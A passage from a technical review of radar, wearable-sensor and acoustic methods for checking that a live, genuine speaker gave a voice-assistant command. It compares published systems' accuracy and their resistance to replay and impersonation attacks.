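Fitting the circle may be the weakest step. A vibration of 10 µm traces an arc of two degrees, and the centre of a circle is hard to find from such a short arc. RadioMic (Ozturk et al.) avoids the problem by treating the arc as a straight line and measuring movement along it. This loses the exact size of the movement but keeps its waveform.

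VocalPrint then calculates two kinds of features from the cleaned signal. Vocal source features describe how the vocal folds open and close, and vocal tract features describe how the throat and mouth reshape the sound. The vocal tract features include mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of a spectrum that speech software has used for decades. A selection step keeps the 39 features that differ most between people and least within one person. Three standard classifiers score these features, and VocalPrint accepts or refuses the speaker based on a weighted sum of the scores. One classifier also compares the speaker with a model of the general population, which Li and colleagues trained on a public collection of microphone recordings of speech. That model may not suit radar signals, though the three classifiers did better together than separately.

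### How well VocalPrint recognised 41 people

The 41 participants, 21 men and 20 women, sat 20 cm from the radar. They read one passage for enrolment and part of another for the test, so the system could not rely on particular words. Each person took a turn as the genuine user, with the other 40 as impostors. Li and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the genuine samples the system accepts and the impostor samples it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

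With 20 ms pieces of signal, VocalPrint had a balanced accuracy of 98.52% and took 340 ms to reach a decision. Li and colleagues also report an EER of 4.97%, which seems inconsistent with that accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 98.52% means that the two error rates add up to about 3%, so neither can be above 3% at that threshold, and the EER for the same scores cannot be as high as 5%. Perhaps they used a separate threshold for each user in one calculation and a common threshold in the other. The EER, the worse of the two results, is the one to compare with the roughly 1% that phone sonar achieved.

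| Condition | VocalPrint's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Within 0.5 m | over 98% |
| 0.5 to 2 m | over 95% |
| 4.6 m | about 91.7% |
| Within 1.5 m, turned up to 45 degrees | about 96% |
| Turned 90 degrees | below 70% |
| Moving to music or combing hair | over 98% |
| Writing or pretending to drive | 96% to 98% |
| The same activities without motion compensation | 73% on average |
| Necklace, shirt collar or wool scarf | over 98% |
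| Loud music or speech nearby | 98% to 99% |
| Repeat tests over 30 days, 20 people | 98% to 99% |

The figure for 90 degrees comes from the longer journal version of *VocalPrint* (2023), which also tested people who enrolled in English and logged in speaking Chinese, or the reverse. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above, which supports the claim that the system responds to something about the speaker's body rather than habits of phrasing. Noise made no difference, which is the system's clearest advantage over a microphone. Authenticating people was harder while they were writing or driving than while they were combing their hair, because their arms sometimes came between the radar and the neck.

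The spoofing tests covered four kinds of attack. In the first, the researchers played a user's recorded passphrase through a model throat with silicone skin, and VocalPrint accepted 3 of 200 attempts (1.5%). It has a separate liveness check for this case, which uses the motion compensation stage's measurements of how far the body drifts between chirps. A source that never drifts is unlikely to be a person. In the second, the researchers put the vibrating device on a real person's throat, so the small movements of a living body were present. VocalPrint accepted 9 of 200 attempts (4.5%), and Li and colleagues think it rejected the rest because of distortion from the device.

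The other two attacks never succeeded. In one, ten volunteers watched the genuine users speak, practised copying them and made 500 attempts. In the other, the researchers recorded radar echoes from genuine users and transmitted them back later. VocalPrint detected every replay because it changes the slope of three randomly chosen chirps each time, which makes old echoes appear to come from the wrong distance. LipPass, whose sonar tone never changes, was much more vulnerable to replayed echoes.

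Li and colleagues did not test a plain loudspeaker, the usual tool of a replay attack. A loudspeaker's diaphragm also vibrates, so a radar aimed at the loudspeaker would still have movement to measure.

### Why a throat and a loudspeaker look different to radar

Ozturk and colleagues designed RadioMic to recover sound from vibrating objects. It picked up speech and music from loudspeakers and even from aluminium foil near one, including through a double layer of glass, so the same hardware could be used for eavesdropping. RadioMic locates a sound source by its symmetrical Doppler shifts. A vibrating surface moves towards the radar as much as away from it, so it produces matching shifts in both directions, whereas a person standing up or walking produces uneven ones.

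Because RadioMic recovers speech from loudspeakers so readily, the presence of a speech-like vibration cannot prove that anyone is speaking. Ozturk and colleagues therefore looked for physical differences between the two sources, and found three:

- Skin and loudspeaker materials reflect radio waves differently. The throat returned a weaker echo at frequencies around zero, where stationary surfaces appear.
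- A living body is never quite still. Slight body movements and the movement of the vocal tract make the throat's echo vary more over time, which adds energy at low frequencies.
- Skin and tissue lie between the vocal folds and the radar. They damp the higher frequencies of the voice more than a loudspeaker does.

RadioMic's liveness test calculates the share of the radar spectrum's energy that lies between 35 and 60 Hz. This band is below the pitch of nearly all speech, so energy there comes mostly from body movement. The test identified the source correctly 95% of the time from 40 ms of signal and 99.2% from 320 ms.

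The improvement with longer recordings is expected, because they can separate frequencies that are closer together. A 40 ms recording can only separate frequencies about 25 Hz apart, so it gives a single measurement for the whole 35 to 60 Hz band, and some energy from neighbouring frequencies must leak into it. A 320 ms recording can separate frequencies about 3 Hz apart.

These results come from one person, who recited five sentences in two languages. The researchers played recordings of the same sentences through loudspeakers at the same distance and a similar volume. This is a fair comparison for a first demonstration, but other people may fidget less and other loudspeakers may reflect radar differently. The test also doesn't show whether radar can identify the speaker.

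### Adding a microphone or the lips

Movement interferes with radar and noise interferes with microphones, so each sensor can compensate for the other's weakness. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *WavoID* and tested it on 100 people aged 16 to 47, who spoke short voice-assistant commands half a metre from the sensors.

WavoID first splits the radar and microphone signals into components and compares every radar component with every microphone component. Those that correlate probably come from the voice, because a passing car affects only the microphone and a swaying body affects mainly the radar. WavoID discards the components without a match and rebuilds both signals from the rest. The voice and the change in radar phase are only partly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.49 in ten recordings of one person.

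WavoID then checks for a live speaker. It measures the strength of the radar echo, which depends partly on how skin reflects radio waves, and examines the lowest and highest frequencies in the microphone recording, where loudspeakers tend to distort the sound. It compares both with the user's enrolled profile and rejects anything outside the range of that user's genuine samples. If a sample passes, a neural network combines the radar and microphone signals to decide who is speaking.

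For the radar half of the liveness check, Liu and colleagues assume that only the skin's reflectivity varies, but an echo also weakens with distance and changes as the speaker turns. If a user enrolled at half a metre and logs in from two metres, the check could mistake their skin for a different material. Tests at other distances suggest that the complete system tolerates such changes, with balanced accuracy above 97% up to 3 m, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the liveness check alone rejected genuine users at each distance.

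Across all 100 people, WavoID had an EER of 1.24%. To test its security, Liu and colleagues attacked both sensors at once. Each attack combined one of three sounds (replayed speech, a live impression, or audio altered to mislead the recognition software) with either a vibrating model throat or interference from a second radar. The attacks targeted five users, and WavoID accepted between 0.72% and 0.85% of the malicious samples, depending on the combination. The tests did not measure whether a genuine user could still log in during the interference.

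The same study contains the most useful check on VocalPrint. Liu and colleagues trained several systems on the same data and compared them under noise and movement:

| System | Noise | Movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGVox (microphone only) | 64.1% | 76.5% | 53.6% |
| VocalPrint (radar only) | 96.9% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| WavoID (radar and microphone) | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

VocalPrint's balanced accuracy under noise was slightly below the 98% to 99% its developers had reported, but under movement it fell to 63.3%, compared with 96% or more in the original tests. The two papers share five authors, so unfamiliarity with VocalPrint probably doesn't explain the drop. The movements were larger than in the original tests, with participants sitting down, standing up and walking about instead of combing their hair or writing. Liu and colleagues also trained VocalPrint on only a few hundred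 short samples, which may have been too few. Either way, the original movement results seem to apply only to people who stay roughly where they are.

WavoID's own figures also call for caution, because teams tend to put more work into their new system than into the older ones they compare it with. WavoID took an average of 2.2 seconds to respond on a server with a graphics processor, over six times as long as VocalPrint.

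Radar can also measure lip movement along with throat vibration, as Dong and Yao do in *Secure MmWave-Radar-Based Speaker Verification for IoT Smart Home* (2021). Hao, Peng and colleagues report that a system of this kind, apparently Dong and Yao's, verified speakers with 95.93% accuracy. They object that measuring both takes more computing and that a mask hides the lips. Their own system, mmSafe, uses only throat vibration.

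mmSafe keeps only vibrations between 90 and 200 Hz. It calculates MFCCs, along with how quickly they change and how quickly that rate changes, and turns the combination into an image. A classifier then sorts the images into two groups, the enrolled speaker and everything else. At 20 cm it verified the speaker with 93.4% accuracy and missed 5.8% of playback attacks.

Those figures come from a small test with one enrolled speaker and nine "attackers", one of which was a loudspeaker. The test used ten single words from each. The researchers do not show that the method works for any other user. None of the three sets of features alone distinguished the enrolled speaker from playback with more than 56.3% accuracy, but the weighted combination reached 94.2%. That increase is surprisingly large, given that two of the sets are calculated directly from the first.

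mmSafe's error rates also rose quickly with distance. They exceeded 20% for both verification and playback beyond 20 cm, and were 27.3% and 26.2% at 1 m. Verification accuracy fell to 78.2% outdoors and to 67.4% when the speaker wore a mask. The mask result weakens the argument against lip sensing, because a mask normally leaves the throat uncovered. mmSafe may have picked up vibration from the face as well as the neck.

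Hao, Peng and colleagues also argue that their 90 to 200 Hz filter would block radio attacks, which use frequencies thousands of times higher. But they confuse the frequency of the radio wave with the frequency of the vibration that the software extracts from it. The filter acts only on the vibration, so it doesn't block radio attacks. VocalPrint's changing chirps do protect against replayed radar signals.

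These systems therefore give quite different kinds of assurance:

| System | Does it test for a live body? | Does it recognise the user? |
|---|---|---|
| VocalPrint | Yes, from small body movements | Yes |
| RadioMic | Yes, from energy at 35 to 60 Hz | No |
| WavoID | Yes, from skin reflection and loudspeaker distortion | Yes |
| mmSafe | Not separately; a loudspeaker counts as another wrong speaker | Yes, tested on one user |

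Dong and Yao's system also verifies who is speaking. Identity checks and liveness checks fail in different ways. RadioMic would accept a live impostor, while mmSafe can reject a loudspeaker only if its vibration does not resemble the owner's.

### What the radar cannot pick up

Radar measures throat vibration reliably only during voiced sounds. A radar check has to skip unvoiced sounds such as [s] and [t], or rely on something else for them, such as lip movement. Whispered speech has no voiced sounds, so this measurement is unreliable for whispers.

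Radar picks up higher frequencies poorly, even in voiced sounds. *Detection of the Vibration Signal from Human Vocal Folds* (2017), by Chen, Li and colleagues, compared a 94 GHz radar with a microphone and a vibration sensor. Their measurements agreed well for the pitch of the voice and its second and third harmonics (the components at two and three times the pitch), but the radar signal was weaker at higher frequencies. RadioMic recovered nothing above 2 kHz without a neural network to fill in the missing frequencies, and speech it recovered from a throat was often hard to understand.

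Designers can also filter out useful signal. *A Speech Production Model for Radar* (Lenz, Rong and colleagues, 2025) cites vibration ranges of 90 to 500 Hz for men's vocal folds and 150 to 1,000 Hz for women's. mmSafe's filter removes frequencies above 200 Hz, so it would remove even the basic pitch of many women's and children's voices.

Clothing seems to be a fairly small problem. VocalPrint worked through a wool scarf, and WavoID's balanced accuracy mostly stayed above 97% when people wore down coats, perhaps because the microphone made up for a weaker echo. Denser obstacles, such as an arm across the neck, block the signal because radio waves at 77 GHz penetrate poorly.

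The direction the user faces matters more. VocalPrint was close to useless when the user faced sideways. Li and colleagues suggest enrolling users from several angles, much as some phones do for face recognition, but they had not tested this, and it would lengthen enrolment. Direction is a bigger problem for a smart speaker in a kitchen than for a radar in a car or on a desk, where the user can be expected to face roughly one way.

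Other people interfere mainly when they are about as far from the radar as the user. In the journal version of VocalPrint, a second person speaking 50 cm behind the user made little difference, but a person 20 cm to one side caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Judging by the seating plan, that person was about 8 cm further from the radar than the user, so their echoes were two bins apart. Echoes from people walking about are easier to remove, and WavoID's balanced accuracy stayed between 97% and 99% with up to five people walking and talking around the user.

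Illness can also make a speaker harder to verify. mmSafe's verification accuracy fell from 93.4% to 84.2% when the speaker was hoarse from a cold. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that VocalPrint is not robust to a cold or sore throat. A liveness test such as RadioMic's should be less affected, because it depends on body movement rather than the character of the voice.

### Predicting neck movement from recorded speech

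Researchers had shown that radar picks up something related to speech, but had said little about the exact relation. Lenz and colleagues derive one from the standard model of speech, in which the vocal folds produce a buzz and the vocal tract filters it. If x(t) is the position of the vocal folds at time t, the movement of the neck is

d(t) = k x(t − τ)

where k reflects how well the tissue transmits vibration and τ is the short delay on the way to the skin. The microphone signal takes a different route. The changing airflow through the vocal folds is proportional to the rate of change of x(t), and the vocal tract then filters it to produce speech.

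To predict the neck's movement from a recording, the software first estimates the vocal tract's filtering in each short piece of speech and removes it, which leaves the buzz from the vocal folds. It then adds up the buzz over time (integration) to recover the vocal folds' movement. Finally, it applies a delay and a scaling factor to get the predicted movement of the neck.

Lenz and colleagues tested the model on 66 people, who sat 25 cm from a radar in a sound booth, held an "ah" for about five seconds and read eight sentences. They compared three versions of the microphone signal with the radar signal using log-spectral distance, which is 0 when two spectra are identical and grows as they differ. The average distance was 4.59 for the raw speech, 3.97 for the model's prediction and 5.34 for the buzz on its own. The buzz's larger distance fits the theory, since the buzz represents the rate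 of movement and radar measures position.

The improvement over raw speech is consistent across people but modest, at about 13%. Much of the radar signal remains unexplained, and the model leaves out the jaw, lips and body sway, which a radar aimed at collarbone height may also pick up.

If the neck's movement simply follows the vocal folds, as in this model, the radar signal should contain little information about the vocal tract, yet VocalPrint extracts a set of vocal tract features from it. These features may instead describe the user's neck tissue, or vibration from the face and jaw. They could still distinguish people, but for a different reason from the one Li and colleagues give, and they might then change with posture or weight.

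Such a model is useful for authentication mainly because it predicts a movement that can be compared with the measured one. A system could use that comparison to check whether the throat in front of the radar produced the voice at the microphone. VoxAnchor, another radar system, bases its check on that comparison. Lenz and colleagues compared each person's speech only with the radar signal from the same moment. They did not test how much larger the distance becomes when the speech comes from someone else, or from the same person saying something different.

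## Feeling speech with motion sensors worn or held against the body

A motion sensor can measure the vibration of the skin by touching it, whereas radar measures it from a distance. Earbuds, smart glasses, watches and phones often contain a motion sensor already. If the device sends its readings to a voice assistant, the assistant can compare them with the sound at its microphone and accept only commands that appear in both.

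### How a motion sensor picks up a voice

An accelerometer contains a tiny weight on springs. When the case shakes, the weight lags behind, and the sensor turns the lag into an electrical signal. A gyroscope measures rotation, but vibration also disturbs it. Vibration from the vocal folds reaches these sensors through bone and soft tissue when a device rests on the head, neck or chest. Airborne sound also shakes a device, but only slightly, and the effect fades within a few tens of centimetres.

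A motion sensor worn or held against the body records much less of the voice than a microphone does. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Eve Said Yes*, found almost nothing above 2 kHz in speech that had travelled through bone. Gravity and body movement also dominate the raw readings, so software has to filter them out before it can use the voice.

The sampling rate sets another limit, because a sensor can only represent frequencies up to half that rate. The two smartwatches in *WearID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) contain accelerometers that can take at least 1,600 samples a second, but the watches' software limits them to 100 or 200 to save power. At 200 samples a second, the highest frequency they can represent is 100 Hz, which is below the pitch of most voices.

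A faster vibration still affects the readings, but it appears at a false lower frequency. This is called aliasing:

f_alias = |f − N f_s|

Here f is the true frequency, f_s is the sampling rate and N is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Suppose a voice has a pitch of 170 Hz and the sensor takes 200 samples a second. The vibration completes 0.85 of a cycle in the 5 ms between samples, which gives the same readings as a slower vibration that moves 0.15 of a cycle backwards. The slower vibration has a frequency of 0.15 × 200 = 30 Hz, which matches the formula's result, |170 − 200| = 30.

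Vibrations at 230 Hz and 370 Hz would also appear at 30 Hz, so software cannot work out the original frequency from the reading alone. However, it can use the microphone's recording of the full voice to calculate where each frequency should appear in the sensor's readings, then check whether it does.

### VAuth compares the two signals piece by piece

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a system that avoids aliasing by using a much faster sensor. Its accelerometer is less than 8 mm long and responds to vibrations up to 11 kHz. It fits on glasses, earbuds or a necklace and sends its readings over Bluetooth. The researchers connected VAuth to Google Now, then the voice assistant on Android phones. When the user says "OK Google", the wearable starts transmitting, and the assistant holds the command until a server has compared the accelerometer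 readings with the microphone recording.

The comparison has five steps:

1. **Cleaning.** A filter removes vibration below 100 Hz, which comes mostly from walking and breathing. The software converts both signals to 8,000 samples a second, removes sudden spikes and scales the signals to the same height.
2. **Alignment.** It slides one signal along the other and keeps the position where they correlate most strongly.
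3. **Silencing.** It finds the stretches where the accelerometer picked up significant energy and mutes the microphone signal everywhere else. This removes anything the assistant heard while the wearer was silent.
4. **Checking each segment.** It looks for the regular pulses of the vocal folds. It discards a segment if the pulses last less than 20 ms, if their rate is outside 80 to 333 Hz, or if their spacing differs by more than 25% between the two sensors. It also discards segments whose signals correlate only weakly.
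5. **Decision.** It joins the remaining segments and measures their correlation at 1,001 time offsets. A classifier then decides whether the pattern is a match. If it is, the assistant receives only the sound that passed the checks.

The correlation at each offset uses the same formula as cosine similarity between two embeddings, so it reaches 1 when one signal is a scaled copy of the other. In Feng and colleagues' worked example, a segment of real speech scored 0.52.

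New users do not have to enrol. One of the researchers recorded 44 English speech sounds with both sensors, and the classifier learned from all 1,936 pairings of them. Everyone else in the tests used the same classifier.

### How VAuth performed

The 18 participants each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, first standing still and then jogging. VAuth matched more than 97% of commands on average when participants stood still. To measure false matches, the researchers paired the vibration from one command with the sound of a different command by the same person, and VAuth accepted 0.09% of these pairs.

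Most of the failures came from two people wearing the necklace, who spoke more quietly than the others. Jogging made no difference overall but improved the results for those two, probably because people raise their voices when they run.

Four native speakers repeated the test in Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Persian. The only poor result was for Korean with the glasses. Feng and colleagues attribute it to a lack of nasal consonants in Korean, but Korean has three (m, n and ng). The study they cite is about speakers weakening these sounds, which might reduce vibration at the nose. Because each language had only one speaker, loose glasses could explain the result equally well.

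Single sounds were harder to match than commands. In a test with two speakers, VAuth matched 82 of 88 speech sounds correctly and wrongly matched about 0.6% of the other pairings. Feng and colleagues argue that false matches become rarer as a command gets longer, because a coincidence has to continue through every sound. They show that the chance of a false match is at most

e^(−2n(θ − m)²)

where n is the number of sounds, θ is the matching threshold and m is the average correlation between unrelated sounds. Suppose θ is 0.4 and m is 0.1. For "Take a picture", with about ten sounds, the limit is 17%, while for a command with 40 sounds it is 0.07%. The formula treats each sound as independent of its neighbours, which is not true of speech, so the measured rates are better evidence. But it does show why short commands are the hardest to protect.

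### Loud sounds, garbled commands and daily wear

VAuth's security depends on the third and fourth steps. If the wearer is silent, the software mutes everything an attacker plays. If the wearer is speaking, the attacker's sound has to match the wearer's vibration from moment to moment, and even a recording of the wearer saying something else won't match. Feng and colleagues also reduced speech to the features a speech recogniser uses, then rebuilt it from those features. The rebuilt speech failed to match the original speaker's vibration in 99% of 3,240 comparisons. Attacks that garble a command so that only software can understand it depend on the same features, so they should fail too.

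A very loud sound could shake the accelerometer directly, so the researchers played noise straight at the sensor at three volumes. The sensor picked up the loudest noise, at 90 dB, from up to 30 cm away, and the two quieter ones from no more than 5 cm. Cotton clothing over the sensor did not change the 30 cm limit. An attacker would therefore have to play something very loud within arm's reach of the wearer, who would surely notice.

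VAuth's main drawback is that the user has to wear something. In a survey of 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, 70% were willing to wear at least one version of VAuth. Earbuds were the most popular at 48%, followed by glasses at 38% and the necklace at 35%. The respondents had just read about attacks on voice assistants, so real demand is probably lower. Delay and power are smaller problems. A successful match took 364 ms on average, and Feng and colleagues estimate that a coin-sized battery would last about a week, with most of the power going to the Bluetooth connection.

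### WearID listens through the air

Wang and colleagues object that VAuth needs a special sensor. WearID uses an ordinary smartwatch, which does not have to touch the throat or face. The user holds the watch near their mouth while giving a command to a smart speaker a metre away, and the watch's accelerometer responds to the sound in the air.

The watches responded only faintly, mainly to sounds between 700 and 3,300 Hz and louder than about 70 dB, and the response had almost vanished 25 cm from the source. This fits the volume of normal speech, which is roughly 60 dB at a metre and 72 dB at 25 cm, close to the 70 dB level.

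WearID uses aliasing, in which frequencies too high for a sensor's sampling rate appear in its readings as lower ones. Microphones filter out such frequencies, but Wang and colleagues say that watch accelerometers do not. WearID keeps the part of the microphone recording that the watch can sense, moves each frequency to where the aliasing formula predicts it will appear, and compares the result with the watch's spectrogram. It tries time shifts of up to half a second because the devices' clocks do not agree exactly. Just resampling both signals to the same rate left correlations below 0.1, even when both sensors had recorded the same word.

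Sensing speech through the air changes which loudspeaker attacks are possible. VAuth relies on vibration from the body, so airborne sound is only interference. WearID senses airborne sound, which a loudspeaker can produce just as well as a mouth can. Its protection depends on distance, because an attacker in another room cannot reach the watch, but a loudspeaker close to the watch could affect both sensors.

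### What the WearID tests covered

Ten people spoke 20 commands with two watches, holding each one horizontally and vertically. When WearID only had to distinguish genuine commands from cases where the watch recorded background noise, it accepted at least 99.6% of genuine commands and no false ones. The harder tests assumed that the owner was talking somewhere else while an attacker addressed the smart speaker. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random genuine command scores higher than a random attack. Guessing would give 50%.

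| What the smart speaker heard | Huawei, horizontal | Huawei, vertical | LG, horizontal | LG, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's voice | 94.46% | 96.81% | 88.85% | 91.34% |
| The owner's voice, imitated or replayed | 89.12% | 91.23% | 86.78% | 88.34% |

The Huawei watch did better even though it took only 100 samples a second, half as many as the LG. At that rate it can capture frequencies only up to 50 Hz, and WearID discards everything below about 30 Hz to remove hand movements, leaving less than half of that range. The sensitivity of the sensor and its casing probably matters more than the sampling rate.

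Wang and colleagues report in their summary that WearID detects 97% of imitation and replay attacks while rejecting only 2% of genuine commands. Their detailed results contradict this. With the threshold set to let through 10% of these attacks, the Huawei watch accepted 91.25% of genuine commands when horizontal and 93.29% when vertical. Detecting 97% of attacks would require a stricter threshold, which could not accept more genuine commands. They fairly point out that these conditions are unusually hard, because an absent owner is usually silent and WearID easily rejects commands when the watch picks up no speech.

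They also tested attacks near the watch. A loudspeaker 25 cm away played commands disguised as noise at full volume. The typical correlation between the two sensors was 0.05 or less, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for genuine commands. Neither watch responded to ultrasound from the same distance, although the smart speaker's microphone did. Wang and colleagues call 25 cm an extreme case, but it is also the edge of the watch's range, where a weak response is expected. They did not test ordinary speech replayed from a loudspeaker near the watch, which is the attack made possible by sensing through the air.

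### A phone against the throat

*Defending Against Voice Spoofing* (Shang, Chen and Wu, 2018), from the team behind SRVoice, also has the user hold the lower end of the phone on the throat. It adds the phone's accelerometer, which takes only 50 samples a second. The software averages the readings over a fifth of a second, which removes most changes faster than a few times a second. That leaves the slow rise and fall of the throat and very little vibration from the vocal folds.

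Seven people each recorded a six-digit passphrase 50 times. The motion check accepted 96.8% of genuine attempts and rejected 88.89% of replays, which makes it the weakest of the system's three checks. The second check, which compares sound from the phone's two microphones, made no errors in quiet conditions. The third check guards against stolen recordings of earlier logins by making the phone buzz for a tenth of a second at a random moment during each login, so a stolen recording would contain an extra buzz. The software detected 159 of 160 buzzes.

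Shang and colleagues report that the three checks together accept 94.38% of live speakers and reject 88.89% of attacks. The first figure is exactly 96.8% multiplied by 97.5%, the buzz detector's score in its worst room, so it seems to have been calculated rather than measured. The second figure is hard to explain, because a speaker has to pass all three checks and the microphone check rejected every attack. The combination should therefore have rejected every attack too.

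Background noise worsened that perfect microphone result. With five training samples and a talk show playing a metre away, the check accepted 82.5% of genuine attempts when the show was at low volume and 27.5% when it was louder. Two more training samples brought acceptance back to 100%. The user also has to sit or stand still while speaking.

### Headsets and earbuds

A headset already touches the user's head. *Secure Voice Input on Augmented Reality Headsets* (Shang and Wu, 2020) used a contact microphone attached to a hat so that it rested near the temple. The microphone contains a crystal that produces a voltage when it bends, so it picks up vibration in solids but almost no airborne sound. A phone recorded the voice through the air.

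For each word, the software compares the two spectrograms between 800 and 2,000 Hz and calculates what proportion of the high-energy area in each also appears in the other. It learns the usual relation between these two proportions from about 20 to 40 of the user's words. It then judges each word in a command and combines the results by vote to decide whether the command is genuine.

The replay test was more demanding than most because the attacker wore the hat and spoke the same sentence along with a recording of the victim. The contact microphone therefore picked up a living person saying the right words at about the right time. The system rejected 98% of these attempts and 99.2% of commands that a bystander spoke loudly. It accepted 97% of genuine commands from the ten volunteers.

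Its errors came mainly from two soft-spoken people and from the hat slipping, which added noise to the vibration signal. Moving the sensor around the temple in 2 cm steps made little difference. Short commands were again a weakness. In an improved version that also resists attackers who know the design, the rejection rate fell as low as 77.5% for three-word sentences but was at least 95% for five-word ones.

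Earbuds can detect jaw movement instead of the voice. Opening the mouth changes the shape of the ear canal, which changes the air pressure inside if an earbud seals the canal. Shang and Wu, in *Voice Liveness Detection for Voice Assistants through Ear Canal Pressure Monitoring*, put a pressure sensor in an earbud and asked ten people to say "Alexa, turn on the light" 50 times each. Most of the useful signal was below 3 Hz. A simple classifier accepted 94.8% of genuine commands, and a neural network accepted 97%. The network rejected 99.5% of replays. The paper gives the simple classifier's rejection rate for replays as 99.25% in one place and 97% in another.

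The earbud has to fit tightly, because a leak lets the pressure equalise. Head movements also change the pressure and lowered the rejection rate by 4%. A slow pressure change shows that the wearer's mouth moved during the command, but reveals little about which words they said. Replaying a recording while the wearer chews or chats would therefore be a harder test than the published ones.

### When someone else wears the device

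A successful VAuth match proves that the registered device was on the body that produced the command, while a WearID match proves only that the watch was close to the source of the sound. Neither shows who was wearing the device. Feng and colleagues accept this and treat the wearable as a key that the owner does not share. If it is lost, the owner can unpair it and pair a new one, which is easier than replacing a compromised voiceprint. Until it is unpaired, anyone who puts it on and speaks will produce matching signals.

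Huang and colleagues designed their system, AirBone, to remove this weakness. The first of its two stages checks whether the sound and the vibration come from the same speech. Bone and tissue distort the voice, which can make a direct comparison of the two waveforms unreliable. If distortion turned a pure tone into one at twice the frequency, the waveforms would have no correlation, even though one caused the other. AirBone therefore picks the five strongest frequencies in each signal and compares how their strength rises and falls over time. This works on four-second clips, whereas Huang and colleagues say that VAuth becomes less accurate when clips are shorter than six seconds.

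The second stage uses the vibration to recognise the wearer. People's skulls and soft tissue differ, so the same word vibrates each head differently. A neural network turns the vibration into an embedding and compares it with the owner's template, much as ordinary speaker verification does with sound.

The researchers collected 8,370 commands from 31 people wearing in-ear microphones and an accelerometer.

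| What AirBone had to distinguish from the owner speaking | EER |
|---|---|
| Speech from elsewhere, with unrelated vibration | 1.1% |
| A replayed recording of the owner | 4.0% |
| An imitation of the owner's voice | 4.5% |
| Another wearer, after the owner enrolled with 40 seconds of speech | 7.0% |
| Another wearer, after the owner enrolled with 8 seconds of speech | 11.4% |

Recognising the wearer was clearly harder than matching the signals. The last two figures come from only five people, because the network had trained on the other 26. Huang and colleagues give AirBone an overall success rate of 95.5%, but this assumes the system only has to decide which of its known users is speaking. A thief is usually a stranger, so the 7.0% is more relevant to a stolen device.

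A thief could also try using a loudspeaker to shake the sensor instead of speaking. The sound and vibration would then match because they would come from the same source. But the loudspeakers added high-frequency vibration that a head does not produce, and classifiers using the network's embeddings detected it with 97% to 99.7% accuracy on three devices.

Movement affected AirBone more than VAuth. Adding vibration from nodding, turning and moving about, at the same strength as the voice, raised the EER of AirBone's first stage from 1.4% to 5.5%. Loud background noise at the microphone barely affected it. AirBone's filter keeps everything above 20 Hz, while VAuth's starts at 100 Hz, which may explain part of the difference. VAuth's joggers also spoke louder to compensate, which AirBone's speakers couldn't do because the vibration was added after they were recorded.

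AirBone leaves the ordinary voice check to the assistant, and the two checks should work well together. A thief who speaks naturally has to pass both the voice check and the vibration check. Playing a clone of the owner's voice might pass the voice check, but the sound wouldn't match the vibration of the thief's head. Later work on smart glasses also uses vibration to identify the wearer. In AuthGlass, Xu and colleagues combine it with the voice and the sound field, and report over 97% authentication accuracy.

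## Sensing a speaker from across a room

Phones, headsets and watches are usually close to the user's mouth, but a smart speaker takes commands from people sitting on the sofa or walking through the room, perhaps while the television is on and others are talking. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, whose 2025 version presents a defence for smart speakers, attributes their weakness to the broadcast nature of voice, since any sound that reaches the microphones might count as a command.

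In *Using Sonar for Liveness Detection to Protect Smart Speakers against Remote Attackers*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2020) recall two of the best-known incidents, neither of which was an attack. Television audio led Amazon Echo speakers to order dollhouses, and an advertisement prompted Google Home speakers to describe a Whopper burger. They are concerned about an attacker who takes over a television or baby monitor and uses its loudspeaker to give a more harmful order, such as to open the front door.

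They also surveyed 411 smart speaker owners. Just over 60% said they gave commands from within 2 m, and about 80% from within 3 m. More than 80% would accept having to come within 2 m for sensitive commands.

### How quickly an echo fades

Sound spreads out as it travels, so a microphone further from the source receives less energy. Sun and colleagues use this relation to estimate how far a voice is from a phone:

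E₁d₁² = E₂d₂²

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies at distances d₁ and d₂. A voice 2 m away delivers a hundredth of the energy it would from 20 cm.

An echo loses energy in both directions. The tone spreads out on its way to the speaker's face, and the small part that the face reflects spreads out again on its way back:

echo energy ∝ (1/d²) × (1/d²) = 1/d⁴

At 2 m, the echo therefore has a ten-thousandth of the energy it would have at 20 cm. The formula is for a small reflector, so it overstates the loss very close to the device. A large flat wall reflects more like a mirror, so its echo weakens only with the square of the distance. The tone travelling directly from the device's loudspeaker to its microphones doesn't weaken at all as the user walks away. At a distance, the device has to detect the mouth's faint echo against both of these signals.

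Radio waves also weaken as they spread, though VocalPrint's radar still worked fairly well at 4.6 m. Most room-scale checks compensate for the weaker signal by detecting movements larger than those of the lips, or by combining several microphones.

### Detecting that someone is in the room

The simplest check is whether anyone is in the room. *EchoSafe* (Alanwar, Balaji and colleagues, 2017) has a smart speaker send out a pulse of sound after each critical command and analyse the echoes. It detected the user's presence with 93.13% accuracy. This protects against commands that an attacker plays in an empty house. Lee and colleagues object that EchoSafe needs retraining whenever the furniture moves.

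Wi-Fi can also detect people. A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver by many paths at once, some direct and others by way of walls, furniture and bodies. Wi-Fi equipment already measures the combined effect, called channel state information (CSI), for many narrow frequency bands. For one band, the measurement is

H = Σ aₖ e^(−j2πdₖ/λ)

where aₖ is the strength of the signal arriving by path k, dₖ is the length of that path and λ is the wavelength. Each term behaves like a clock hand of length aₖ that makes one full turn for every wavelength of path, and H is the result of laying the hands end to end. When someone moves, the paths that bounce off their body change length. Those hands turn, and H changes.

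VSButton, by Lei and colleagues, uses these changes to detect people moving indoors and switches on the voice assistant only when it detects movement. Meng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Liveness Detection for Voice User Interface via Wireless Signals in IoT Environment* (2021), give its range as 8 m and point out that, with VSButton, someone sitting or lying down has to move before giving a command.

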